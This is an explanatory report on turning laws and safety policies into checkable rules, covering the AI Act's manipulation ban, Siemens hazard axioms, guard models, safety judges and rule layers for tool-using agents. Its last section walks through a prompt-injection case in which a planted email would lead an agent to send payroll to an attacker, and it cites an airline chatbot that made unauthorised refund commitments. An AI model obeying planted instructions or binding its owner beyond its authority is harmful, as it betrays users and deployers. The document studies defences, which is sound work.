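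Direct File, a free US government program, let taxpayers file federal returns in 2024 and 2025. It cost $16 million and took more than two years to build, according to *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program with more than 16,000 lines of code.

One rule from the 2025 US tax forms shows why this is feasible. Most taxpayers can deduct state and local taxes up to a cap, which shrinks as income rises:

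$$\text{cap}=\max\{10{,}000,\;40{,}000-0.3\times\max(0,\;\text{income}-500{,}000)\}$$

The cap is $25,000 for an income of $550,000. The formula cannot misdescribe the cap, because the law creates the cap by defining it. Harm, however, exists whether or not a law mentions it, so a legal definition of harm can miss cases that people recognise as harmful.

Tax forms also leave much of the judgment to whoever fills them in. In the 26 forms that Han and colleagues studied, 1,021 of 1,847 cells (55 percent) were raw inputs. A program can add up charitable gifts without deciding whether a payment was a gift or the price of a dinner.

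The rule for negligence is also short. Roughly, a person is liable if they owed someone a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused damage as a result. But a court has to decide what care was reasonable and what would have happened if the person had taken it. In an assault case, it may have to decide whether a raised fist was a threat or a joke. Sergot and colleagues mention early programs for personal-injury claims and for assault and battery. The assault and battery program tried to combine rules with reasoning from previous cases, presumably because the rules alone left too much undecided.

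### "Significant harm" in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. In force since 2 February 2025, it is one of the few laws that makes harm from AI part of a prohibition. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold. As a rule, it looks roughly like this:

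```
banned(Act, System) :-
    market_or_use(Act, System),              % 1
    deploys(System, Technique),
    manipulative(Technique),                 % 2
    distorts(Technique, Person, Decision),   % 3
    harm_from(Decision, Victim, Harm),       % 4
    significant(Harm).                       % 4
```

Here `manipulative` also covers subliminal and deceptive techniques. `distorts` requires that the system aims to impair, or does impair, someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. `harm_from` includes harm that is only reasonably likely, and the victim can be someone other than the person the system manipulated.

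| Condition | What a program can check | What needs a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marketing or use | Whether the system is on sale or in use | Borderline cases of an "AI system" |
| 2. Technique | Whether a video contains images too brief to notice | Whether a message manipulates or lawfully persuades |
| 3. Distorted decision | Whether users in a trial chose differently with the technique | Whether it appreciably impaired their ability to decide |
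| 4. Significant harm | Recorded injuries and sums of money lost | Whether the harm was significant, and reasonably likely |

All four conditions are necessary, so a system that fails any one of them falls outside this ban. A program can therefore clear some systems, such as software that nobody has marketed or used, without any judgment about harm. But it cannot use the middle column alone to establish that a system is banned.

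The third condition contains a counterfactual, and the law specifies the baseline as the decision the person would have made without the technique. As with drugs, a randomised trial can estimate the technique's average effect but can't identify the users whose decisions it changed. The guidelines partly avoid this problem by usually taking the "average" member of the targeted group as the benchmark. But where manipulation is highly personalised, authorities may have to examine its effect on specific individuals.

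Even the second condition has an exception that depends on other laws. Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

### Can a program recognise significance?

The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and recommends considering the harm's severity, context, scale, duration and reversibility, as well as the victims' vulnerability. Deaths and serious injuries are significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort usually are not.

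A programmer could start with the default that short-lived, reversible harm is not significant. One exception would cover harm that occurs frequently, and another would cover children, for whom a lesser harm may be significant. But these rules leave "short-lived" and "frequently" undefined, and the guidelines give neither weights for combining the factors nor a threshold for financial harm. A loss of €500 might be trivial to a banker and leave a pensioner unable to pay the rent.

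The guidelines also give two general principles that can conflict. Authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly, because a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But when judging whether harm is significant, they should take a comprehensive approach to protection that includes considering indirect harm. A defeasible program would need a rule for which principle overrides the other in a borderline case.

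One of the Commission's examples is a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. If it exploits their vulnerabilities and a heart attack is a reasonably likely result, the ban can apply even if the provider did not intend harm. But it also matters whether the provider took appropriate preventive measures. A programmer who translated only the article would miss this factor, which is discussed in the guidelines but not in the article.

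The program's most defensible answer would resemble the one about Peter, stating that the chatbot is banned if its technique was manipulative, it impaired users' decisions, and the likely harm was significant. These conditions are a useful checklist for an investigator. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

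### Naming the output instead

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to add a different kind of ban. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes it as covering systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. A system is banned if it is intended to generate such material. It is also banned if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to stop.

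In this summary, the new ban has no threshold for harm. Legislators decided in advance that this material is harmful enough to ban, much as editors decide that a pair of drugs is dangerous. Part of the ban is therefore testable, because an inspector can repeat a set of prompts and count the prohibited images. However, an image does not show whether the person in it consented, and someone still has to decide which safety measures are adequate. The ban is also much narrower and would not cover the well-being chatbot or a new kind of manipulation that nobody had thought to name.

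### Language models as translators

Translating a law into code by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. Han and colleagues had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code. Software compared each cell with human-written returns and sent errors back to the model to fix. The team then tested the finished code on separate returns written by accountants. The table shows the share of 2025 returns with no errors.

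| Model | No code, with web search | Code, one attempt | Code, general self-repair | Code, cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

The best error rate fell from 34 percent without code to zero with it, but these rates may not be directly comparable. Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, yet the percentages without code fit a set of 50 and those with code fit a set of 40. The gains from repair are more certain because the columns that show them appear to use the same returns.

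A perfect score also leaves some of the code untested, because the test returns exercised only about 73 percent of the program's branches (the alternative paths it can take for different taxpayers). In a stricter check, Han and colleagues compared 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 with human-written versions. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, proved 43 pairs equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. The model was wrong in six of these, and the human-written version was wrong in the seventh, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of $200,000. A proof of equivalence therefore establishes that code is correct only if the version it is compared with is correct, a limitation shared by other formal specifications for AI.

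Tax returns have an answer for every cell, so repair software has something to aim at. No such answer key exists for "significant harm". Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, therefore compared models' translations with one another. They illustrate the method with an invented law under which an organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis (*b*) and no ground for deletion applies. The law lists two grounds, an expired retention period (*p*) and a request for erasure (*e*), without stating whether one is enough. The two readings are

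$$f_A=b\wedge\neg(p\vee e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_B=b\wedge\neg(p\wedge e)$$

The first requires deletion when either ground applies, and the second only when both do. A logic solver finds that they disagree exactly when there is a legal basis and only one ground applies. Another model can then turn this pattern into a story for a lawyer, such as one about a hospital whose retention period has expired but whose patient has not requested erasure.

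Vernie and Grabmair had nine models translate ten EU provisions, which gave 360 pairs of translations. In 304 pairs, the two translations shared enough structure for a useful comparison, and about half of these pairs disagreed on at least one possible case. Closer structural similarity hardly improved agreement, and even in the most similar quarter, only 42 percent of pairs agreed on every possible case.

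One disagreement, over another part of Article 5, concerned a company that sells police a system for inferring people's race from their faces. Four models' translations banned the system and four allowed it. They differed on an exception for law enforcement, which the first four applied only to lawfully acquired data and the other four applied to any law-enforcement use. Legal commentators also disagree about the wording, so better logic would not have settled the question.

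In another case, a model wrongly treated a rule about who must prove that a contract term was negotiated as an extra condition for the term to be unfair. Comparing models can reveal such an error only if another model avoids it. The models also had only the text of each article, without the guidelines, related articles or case law that a lawyer would consult.

Other experiments show more basic failures. *Know Your Limits* (2026) asked models to write legal problems as code for a logic solver, with three rounds of repair. Claude's classifications were wrong in 25.5 percent of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.7 percent, and 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's output remained unusable. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) found that models gave a usable starting point on the US tax code but made many errors.

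Code that runs but has the wrong meaning is harder to notice. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports four translations by a model from January 2024. Three seemed correct at first but were wrong. One, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so an object 400 kilometres directly above another counted as zero metres away. Current models would probably avoid that mistake, but the disagreement over police use of biometrics came from much newer models.

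### Who would play the court's part?

Lawyers can reply that vague terms are useful. Legislators write "reasonable care" or "significant harm" because they cannot foresee every case, and they leave courts to settle the meaning case by case. A judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can recognise a harm that no list mentions. Later courts follow or distinguish the decision, so the term gradually becomes clearer. On this view, a programmer who replaces "significant" with a fixed number removes what lets the law adapt.

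This is a good defence of vague laws, but it depends on institutions that a machine check usually lacks. Under the AI Act, anyone affected can complain to a national authority, which can investigate and impose a fine. Disputes between countries can go to the Commission, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation. Much of this happens after the system has acted, when there is evidence of what it did, but a constraint layer has to be applied before that evidence exists.

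Human reviewers could take unclear cases. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 is unclear, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 500 hours a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers. If 1 in 100 were unclear, the service would need 6,250 reviewers. They would also need a record of earlier decisions and a rule for when to follow them, or the same conversation could get a different answer on each shift.

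A language model could answer fast enough, but in the police case the result would have depended on which model the developer picked. A vote among the eight models would have been tied. A ninth model would break the tie without giving anyone a reason to accept the result, and models that share a mistake would outvote one that does not. A developer can also choose the model, write its instructions and hear complaints about it, whereas courts are supposed to be independent of the parties.

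The check needs a default for unclear cases until someone with authority decides them. If it allows the action, any victims may be harmed before the decision, and if it blocks the action, users with harmless requests have to wait. Sergot and colleagues could leave "good character" open because an official would decide before Peter received a passport.

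## Hazard lists for AI systems, in axioms and in prose

Laws such as the AI Act increasingly require companies to assess the risks of their AI systems, so companies need lists of what could go wrong. Siemens has turned part of its list into axioms. Meta and Google, among others, describe hazards in prose and train models to recognise them.

### From a questionnaire to a hazard

Siemens assesses its AI projects with 33 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system processes personal data. Experts apply about 63 business rules by hand to connect the answers to hazards. Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder, in *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning* (2026), used a language model to translate the rules into axioms that a reasoner can apply.

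The axioms draw on two ontologies. AIRO is a public ontology of AI risk, with classes for AI systems, models, outputs and hazards. GARM, an internal Siemens extension, has 130 classes and sorts specific hazards into broader categories.

The worked example is an invented chatbot for a personnel department. It runs without human supervision, uses employees' personal data and writes text. One business rule flags hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, for any system that has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. The inference goes as follows:

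1. Someone answers yes to the questions about having an AI model and producing text.
2. Software turns the answers into facts. `HRChatbot` is an AI system, it has a model called `LLM_FT`, and it produces `TextOut`, which is a text.
3. The reasoner compares these facts with the axiom for the rule:

```
AISystem ⊓ ∃hasModel.AIModel
   ⊓ ∃producesOutput.(Text ⊔ Audio ⊔ Image ⊔ Video)
   ⊑ ∃hasRelevantHazard.{Hallucination}
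```

4. The chatbot meets every condition, so the reasoner adds the fact that hallucination is a relevant hazard for it. GARM files hallucination under reliability and robustness, so the hazard also appears in that category.

The symbol `⊔` means "or", and the braces mark a single named item instead of a class. SNOMED CT's designers left "or" out of their logic to keep reasoning fast, but with only 50 axioms the reasoner finishes in under a second.

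The conclusion means only that someone should think about hallucination. It doesn't indicate how likely a false answer is or whom it would harm. A chatbot that gets the canteen's opening hours wrong would receive the same flag as one that gets the rules on dismissal wrong.

Goyal and colleagues tested 50 axioms on two systems. The chatbot triggered 42 hazards and a real voice assistant triggered 11. For 15 representative axioms, the results matched the experts' assessment on both systems. This is a small test, and the chatbot triggered all 15 axioms, so its results could not have revealed a false alarm among them. A more thorough test would take little effort. The hallucination axiom depends on five answers, so software could try all 32 combinations and confirm that the axiom applies in exactly the 15 combinations where it should.

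### Five kinds of defect

Every axiom written by the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), needed at least one correction. Goyal and colleagues sorted the defects into five types.

| Defect | What went wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name clash | One name stood for both a class and an individual item | The reasoner reported a contradiction |
| Wrong address | A stray `#` stopped one ontology from loading | Importing the file into an ontology editor |
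| Misclassification | The chatbot became a kind of hazard | The reasoner, run on a test system |
| Type too general | An output had the type "modality" instead of "text" | An expected hazard did not appear |
| Mixed files | Rules and project data shared one file | Inference in the database |

The study's abstract describes four of the five types as detectable only by a reasoner. The details support the weaker claim that people cannot see four of them by reading the file. The reasoner reported a contradiction without further help only for the name clash. Even that result is puzzling, because the OWL 2 standard lets a class and an individual share a name and treats the two as unrelated, so something else may have caused the contradiction.

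The misclassification came from the model's second attempt at the hallucination rule, which placed every matching system in the class of hallucination hazards, so the reasoner classified the chatbot as a hazard. If the ontology had stated that nothing is both an AI system and a hazard, the reasoner would have reported a contradiction. Without that statement, someone had to notice the odd result on a test system.

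The overly general type is the most worrying defect for safety, because the missing flag looks the same as the result for a system without that hazard. Text is only one kind of modality, so the reasoner correctly inferred nothing.

### How much labour did the model save?

Goyal and colleagues built their first prototype in hours instead of weeks, which matters because few people know both risk management and description logic. But the model only translated rules that Siemens staff had already written with explicit ANDs and ORs, for hazards the staff had chosen. Experts also had to check which class each question referred to and design the test systems. Goyal and colleagues concede that an ordinary rule engine could run the same rules, and they chose an ontology mainly because it groups hazards and connects to other vocabularies.

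Starting from plain English is harder. In *OG-NSD* (2026), Skaperdas, Cami and Bassiliades had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, draft ontologies from written requirements for cash machines and healthcare. They tested the drafts with competency questions, which a finished ontology should be able to answer, and the best first draft passed 11 of 21.

Sending the errors back to the model did not help. The best repair strategy still passed 11 questions, and its F1 score fell from 0.48 to 0.34. F1 combines the share of a system's output that is correct with the share of the correct answers it finds. When the researchers used failed questions more aggressively to guide repairs, the model kept adding new classes and reasoning became unstable.

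Current models would probably do much better at both tasks, judging by their results on tax forms. Neither study tried to automate deciding what the rules should be. People wrote the competency questions in one study and the business rules in the other. A reasoner cannot detect a hazard that nobody listed or a condition that is too narrow.

Siemens's rule on automated decisions shows the problem. It applies when a system processes personal data and runs at the top level of automation, where people only observe. Suppose a manager approves all the chatbot's decisions without reading them. Someone classifying the chatbot honestly might put it one level lower, and the rule would not apply, even though the axiom translates the rule perfectly.

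### Hazard categories in prose

MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, takes the other approach. Its AILuminate benchmark has a written standard for judging chatbots' answers and more than 24,000 test prompts per language. *AILuminate*, the paper that introduced it, lists 12 hazard categories. Four are kinds of crime: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, and the sexual exploitation of children. The others are hate, defamation, sexual content, indiscriminate weapons, privacy, intellectual property, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law.

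Many of these categories rely on legal definitions, so they share the law's unclear cases. They also describe kinds of content rather than outcomes, so an answer can break the rule on specialised advice without leaving anyone worse off.

A guard model is a learned classifier that applies categories like these to a user's request or a chatbot's answer. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes three designs. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories based on the MLCommons taxonomy. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no verdicts (harmful request, harmful answer, refusal) and no category. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy along with the text and computes the probability of a violation from the scores it assigns to the words "Yes" and "No":

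$$P(\text{violation})=\frac{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{s_{\text{No}}}}$$

If "Yes" scores 2 and "No" scores 1, the probability is 0.73, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the text counts as a violation. Unlike the reasoner's conclusion about the chatbot, this number comes with no list of conditions that the text met.

Guard models give an answer even where the policy conflicts with itself. The hate-speech policy in *Policy Over Purpose* prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. Some people reclaim a slur and use it warmly about their own group, so both clauses can apply to the same sentence. In a set of default rules, an editor would have to state which clause overrides the other, whereas a guard model classifies the sentence without a written priority between them.

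Recent accuracy figures vary with the test. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a guard model for user-written policies. Its smaller version judged 89.3 percent of cases correctly on one test set. The larger version did slightly better on that set but scored only 76.8 percent on another, though this was well above two rival guard models.

Part of the variation comes from the tests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that public benchmarks follow different safety policies, so a guard model can score lower for applying its own policy correctly. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose safety depends on context or policy. Customers can treat these texts as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict they want to be.

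### Do guard models agree?

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models of similar size on about 300,000 sentences from web pages. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with a kappa of 0.60, about as well as the reviewers who looked for adverse events in hospital records. Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with either model (kappa of 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard).

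The models applied partly different criteria. The table shows their most common reasons for flagging a sentence that had passed four simpler filters.

| Guard model | Most common categories |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property (34.7%), privacy (33.9%) |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity (75.1%) |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts (24.0%), politically sensitive topics (22.8%) |

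Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3 percent of those the guard models flagged. This is not a false-alarm rate for chatbots, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students judged whether to remove a document from training data, not whether a chatbot should write it.

Stranisci and colleagues also found that all three models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. For Llama Guard 3, the rates were 38.1 and 21.5 percent. The two groups of sentences may differ in other ways, such as how many are sexual. But if the models did learn to treat the mention itself as a warning sign, reading their lists of categories would not reveal it, whereas people could find ImageNet's bad labels by reading them.

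### The same policy in different words

A prose policy can be worded in many ways without changing its meaning, and a verdict should not depend on which wording the developer chose. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on general language models acting as judges. They gave each judge a written safety policy and a record of what an AI system had done, and the judge returned a verdict of safe or unsafe.

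The researchers then rewrote the policy in three ways that kept its meaning: restructuring sentences, replacing words with synonyms ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moving the exceptions into a section at the top. Three people checked whether the rewrites were equivalent. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, a change that should alter many verdicts.

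The table shows the share of verdicts that changed. Models sometimes change their answer when given the same prompt again, so the three columns for equivalent rewrites show only the changes beyond that rate.

| Judge | Same prompt again | Restructured | Synonyms | Exceptions moved | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
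| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The last column shows that the judges respond to what a policy means, since 515 of the 516 verdicts that changed when the policy became lenient went from unsafe to safe. But most of the cheaper judges also responded to how the policy was arranged. For example, moving the exceptions changed 9.1 percent of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond its normal variation.

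Rewording had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large model in the test. Its verdicts changed no more often than when it received the same prompt again. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile because 31 percent of its changed verdicts came from equivalent rewrites on clear-cut cases, but ordinary randomness could explain those changes. Larger models may therefore be mostly free of the wording problem, though developers often choose small judges for their speed and price.

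Training a model as a guard does not necessarily make it insensitive to the order of items in a policy. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DynaGuard-8B, a guard model for custom policies, fell from 81.65 to 74.23 percent when researchers shuffled the items in its policy. By contrast, the order of axioms in an OWL file has no effect on what can be inferred from them.

### OpenAI's five values

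OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow it and tests whether they do. Its rules work as default rules with priorities, written in English. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule applies when a user asks for help making a bomb, while a user who asks the model to make fun of them overrides a default against abuse.

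The March essay gives several reasons for writing so much down. One is that explicit rules make up for models' limited intelligence, though OpenAI expects this to matter less over time. For example, the Spec once required models to show their working on hard calculations, which they now do without the rule. Another reason, which doesn't depend on intelligence, is that people disagree about which risks are worth taking. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", they would have nothing specific to argue about and the model would make all the decisions.

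On 29 October 2026, OpenAI removed most of the Spec's detailed rules about style and reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

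According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The boundaries work like a list of forbidden acts. Accounting for consequences requires comparing them with what would happen otherwise, and the model has to choose this baseline unless a rule or an example specifies it.

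The March essay gives such an example, in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should help without first demanding an ethical justification. Deaths from smoking are foreseeable, so a model that reasoned only from "minimise harm" might well have refused. The example settles the question much as a court precedent would, and OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution with case law.

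*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions and finds them similar in practice. The red lines and the order of authority are unchanged, and the document still consists of principles and rules of action. Mowshowitz mainly objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, this is an important weakness in the new approach, because a value such as care gives little guidance until someone shows how it applies when values conflict. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

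### Axioms and prose compared

Hazard categories written in prose cover more kinds of text than axioms do. A guard model with a category for non-violent crimes may recognise a new type of fraud, while Siemens's reasoner can never infer a hazard outside its catalogue. But the Siemens rules apply to how a system is built, and some hazards appear only there. A recruitment system can rank applicants unfairly even if every sentence it writes is harmless. Guard models' performance also depends on the language of the text. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that their own guard model's F1 score on one benchmark was 84 in English and 74 in Bengali.

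Axioms are more consistent than prose, since the same questionnaire answers always produce the same hazards. The remaining inconsistency comes from the questionnaire, which two engineers may answer differently for the same system.

Prose is easier to edit than axioms, but an edit may not change the verdicts. *LPG* took texts that broke a policy and deleted only the rule that each one broke, so that the right verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched in 64 percent, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. Adding rules can fail too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that a version of Llama Guard often missed insults that the policy of Bluesky, a social network, explicitly defined as rude, while a general model from the same family followed the policy. Models trained as guards seem to learn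 fixed standards of harm that can override the policy they are given. Deleting an axiom always removes its effect, but writing a new one takes someone who can avoid the defects that Siemens found.

The difference is largest when someone asks for an explanation. For any hazard, the reasoner can list the axiom and the answers that led to it. Given policies of 51 to 100 rules, the larger AdaGuard model reached the right verdict in 88.4 percent of cases but named exactly the right broken rules in only 77.2 percent. So in about one case in nine, the verdict was right but the rules it named were wrong or incomplete. Chen and colleagues' model also writes out its reasons, but they note that there are no correct explanations to check those reasons against.

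Developers can combine the two approaches. *OneShield*, by DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues at IBM (2025), describes a system in which learned detectors label parts of a text as, for example, violent content or one of 13 kinds of personal information. An explicit policy then sets the response to each label, such as masking a phone number or showing a warning. A hospital and a bank can use the same detectors with different policies, and an auditor can read either policy. But if a detector misses a phone number, the system won't apply the rule to mask it.

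## Checking the actions of language-model agents against rules

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email, pay bills or delete files. A guard model can read what the agent writes, but harm may also come from an ordinary-looking action, such as a payment to the wrong account. Developers can therefore put a constraint layer between the agent and its tools to check each action against explicit rules before it runs.

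### One email, step by step

Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to send `payroll.pdf` to Dora. While working, the agent reads an email in which an attacker gives a false address for Dora and claims that it is already verified. This is a prompt injection, an instruction or claim planted in material that an agent will read. An unprotected agent may accept the claim and send the payroll to the attacker. With the check in place, the following happens:

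1. The agent proposes a call to the email tool, with the file and the false address.
2. Grounding software turns the call into symbols. It becomes a `SendEmailAction` with Dora as the intended recipient.
3. A rule states that this kind of action requires a `VerifiedRecipient`. The system's record of verified facts has no such entry for this address. The attacker's claim cannot add one, because only structured results from tools can.
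4. The system delays the email. Another rule states that a contact lookup can supply the missing fact, so the agent proposes a lookup, which goes through the same check.
5. The lookup returns Dora's real address. It conflicts with the one in the proposed email, so the system refuses the call.

If the address had been correct, the email would have gone out after the lookup. A check that could only allow or refuse would have had to either block a legitimate email or let an unverified one through.

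### SecureGARD: ready, waiting or forbidden

SecureGARD's ontology links kinds of action to kinds of state through four relations. An action can *require*, *establish*, *invalidate* or *observe* a state. The rules refer to kinds of action rather than particular tools, so one rule about sending email covers every mail program that the software can map to that kind of action.

The system first tests whether an action stays within what the user authorised. If it does not, the action is forbidden. Otherwise, the system works out which required states are missing:

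$$M=\text{Required}(\text{action})\setminus\text{Verified facts}$$

The action is ready if $M$ is empty and waiting otherwise. After an action succeeds, the system deletes the facts that the action invalidated and adds those that it established or observed.

One rule, fixed from the start, forbids any action that changes something unless the user's request or an approved revision of the plan calls for it. A language model proposes further axioms from training runs, and each needs support from several independent tasks. A reasoner then checks that the enlarged ontology is consistent, and the researchers test each axiom on separate runs and can reject it if it fails. They accepted 24 axioms and froze the ontology before the evaluation.

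The tests used three benchmarks that subject agents to prompt injection. AgentDojo covers office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. ASB covers a wider range of settings, and AgentDyn has changing environments with unfamiliar tools. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for an undefended agent and the second is for the same agent with SecureGARD.

| Benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not attacked |
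|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 27.3% → 0% | 67.4% → 58.8% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8% → 0% | 87.3% → 61.4% |
| ASB | GPT-4o-mini | 49.1% → 0% | 51.7% → 34.8% |
| ASB | Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5% → 0% | 23.7% → 35.3% |
| AgentDyn | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% → 0% | 46.7% → 20.0% |
| AgentDyn | Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2% → 0% | 73.3% → 26.7% |

No attack succeeded in any of the six settings, but in five of them the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks. The trade-off was worst on AgentDyn with Qwen3.8-Flash, where the agent completed nearly two-thirds fewer tasks, although attacks had succeeded only 2.2 percent of the time beforehand. The AgentDojo scores cover all 97 of the benchmark's user tasks, so they seem to include tasks that supplied training evidence, which makes the other two benchmarks the fairer test.

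The zeros are not all due to the ontology. Xiong and colleagues traced 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini. In 421 of them, a separate component altered tool output before the agent read it. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs, and the rules stopped or delayed such an action in 13. Such an action went ahead in 26 runs, but none of them completed the attacker's goal, which is what the benchmark counts as a success.

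The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time. On AgentDojo, 1 of 477 attacks (0.21 percent) succeeded without the reasoning about required states, and about 8 (1.7 percent) succeeded without the rule that ties actions to the user's request. The detailed ontology therefore prevented very few AgentDojo attacks that the other parts would have missed. It seems to have mattered more on ASB, where adding the 24 learned axioms reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4.3 percent to zero.

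### Nous: what the fixed rules caught

In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) study agents that damage the organisation that deploys them. One of their examples is an Air Canada chatbot that committed the airline to refund terms it had not authorised. Under their formal definition, owner-harm occurs when the owner is worse off after the agent's actions than before, and at least one of those actions caused the change.

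Like WordNet's event sense of "harm", this definition compares the victim's condition afterwards with their condition before, not with what it would have been otherwise. If an agent takes a shop's website offline during a break-in and the shop loses a day's sales, the agent has harmed the shop by this definition, even if the thieves would otherwise have taken far more.

Their system, Nous, does not calculate how well off the owner is. It examines actions in four layers:

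- 46 fixed rules in Datalog, a logic-programming language related to Prolog, block known bad patterns, such as recognisable passwords leaving the system.
- A filter lets trivial actions skip the next layer, which saves about 70 percent of the cost.
- A language model judges the remaining actions, with a majority vote over three answers.
- Six fixed audit rules inspect files and sequences of actions for signs of prompt injection that a single action would not show.

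AgentDojo has 27 injection tasks, each with a goal that an attacker wants the agent to carry out. The whole system caught 4 of them. The fixed rules blocked one, and the judge, a learned model, caught three more, all involving private data or money. The audit rules caught no others. The system also wrongly interfered with 2 of the 97 legitimate tasks.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests for criminal help, the same system caught all 176 harmful cases with no false alarms. But Zhang and Jiang had derived the fixed rules from AgentHarm's patterns. Those rules refer to tools for running programs and reading files, while AgentDojo's agents send money, send email and update calendars. A rule written for one tool won't catch the same harm done with another. SecureGARD's shared kinds of action are meant to solve this problem.

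Zhang and Jiang also asked an ordinary language model, in a short prompt, whether the action in each AgentDojo task could harm the user. It flagged 16 of 27, four times as many as Nous. This comparison favours the model, because it was given a description of the attacker's instruction instead of the agent's tool call. In a small pilot where it was given only the tool's name and parameters, it flagged 1 of 12. The model also wrongly flagged 16 percent of AgentHarm's harmless cases. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber true ones if harmful actions were as rare as harmful prescriptions.

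The audit rules did much better on a set of 300 harmful and 150 harmless cases that the researchers built themselves.

| Test | Fixed rules | With the judge | With the audit rules too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (27) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The researchers' own set (300) | not separated | 226 | 256 |

All 30 extra detections were hijackings, in which an attacker takes lasting control of the agent, and they raised the number of hijackings detected from 26 to 56 out of 60. The evidence is weak because the researchers wrote the cases after tuning the system, and a single researcher labelled them all. Still, the results show that explicit rules can catch hijackings that a language-model judge misses. A planted instruction can mislead the judge as well as the agent, but not a fixed rule that looks for a pattern in a file, because the rule does not follow instructions.

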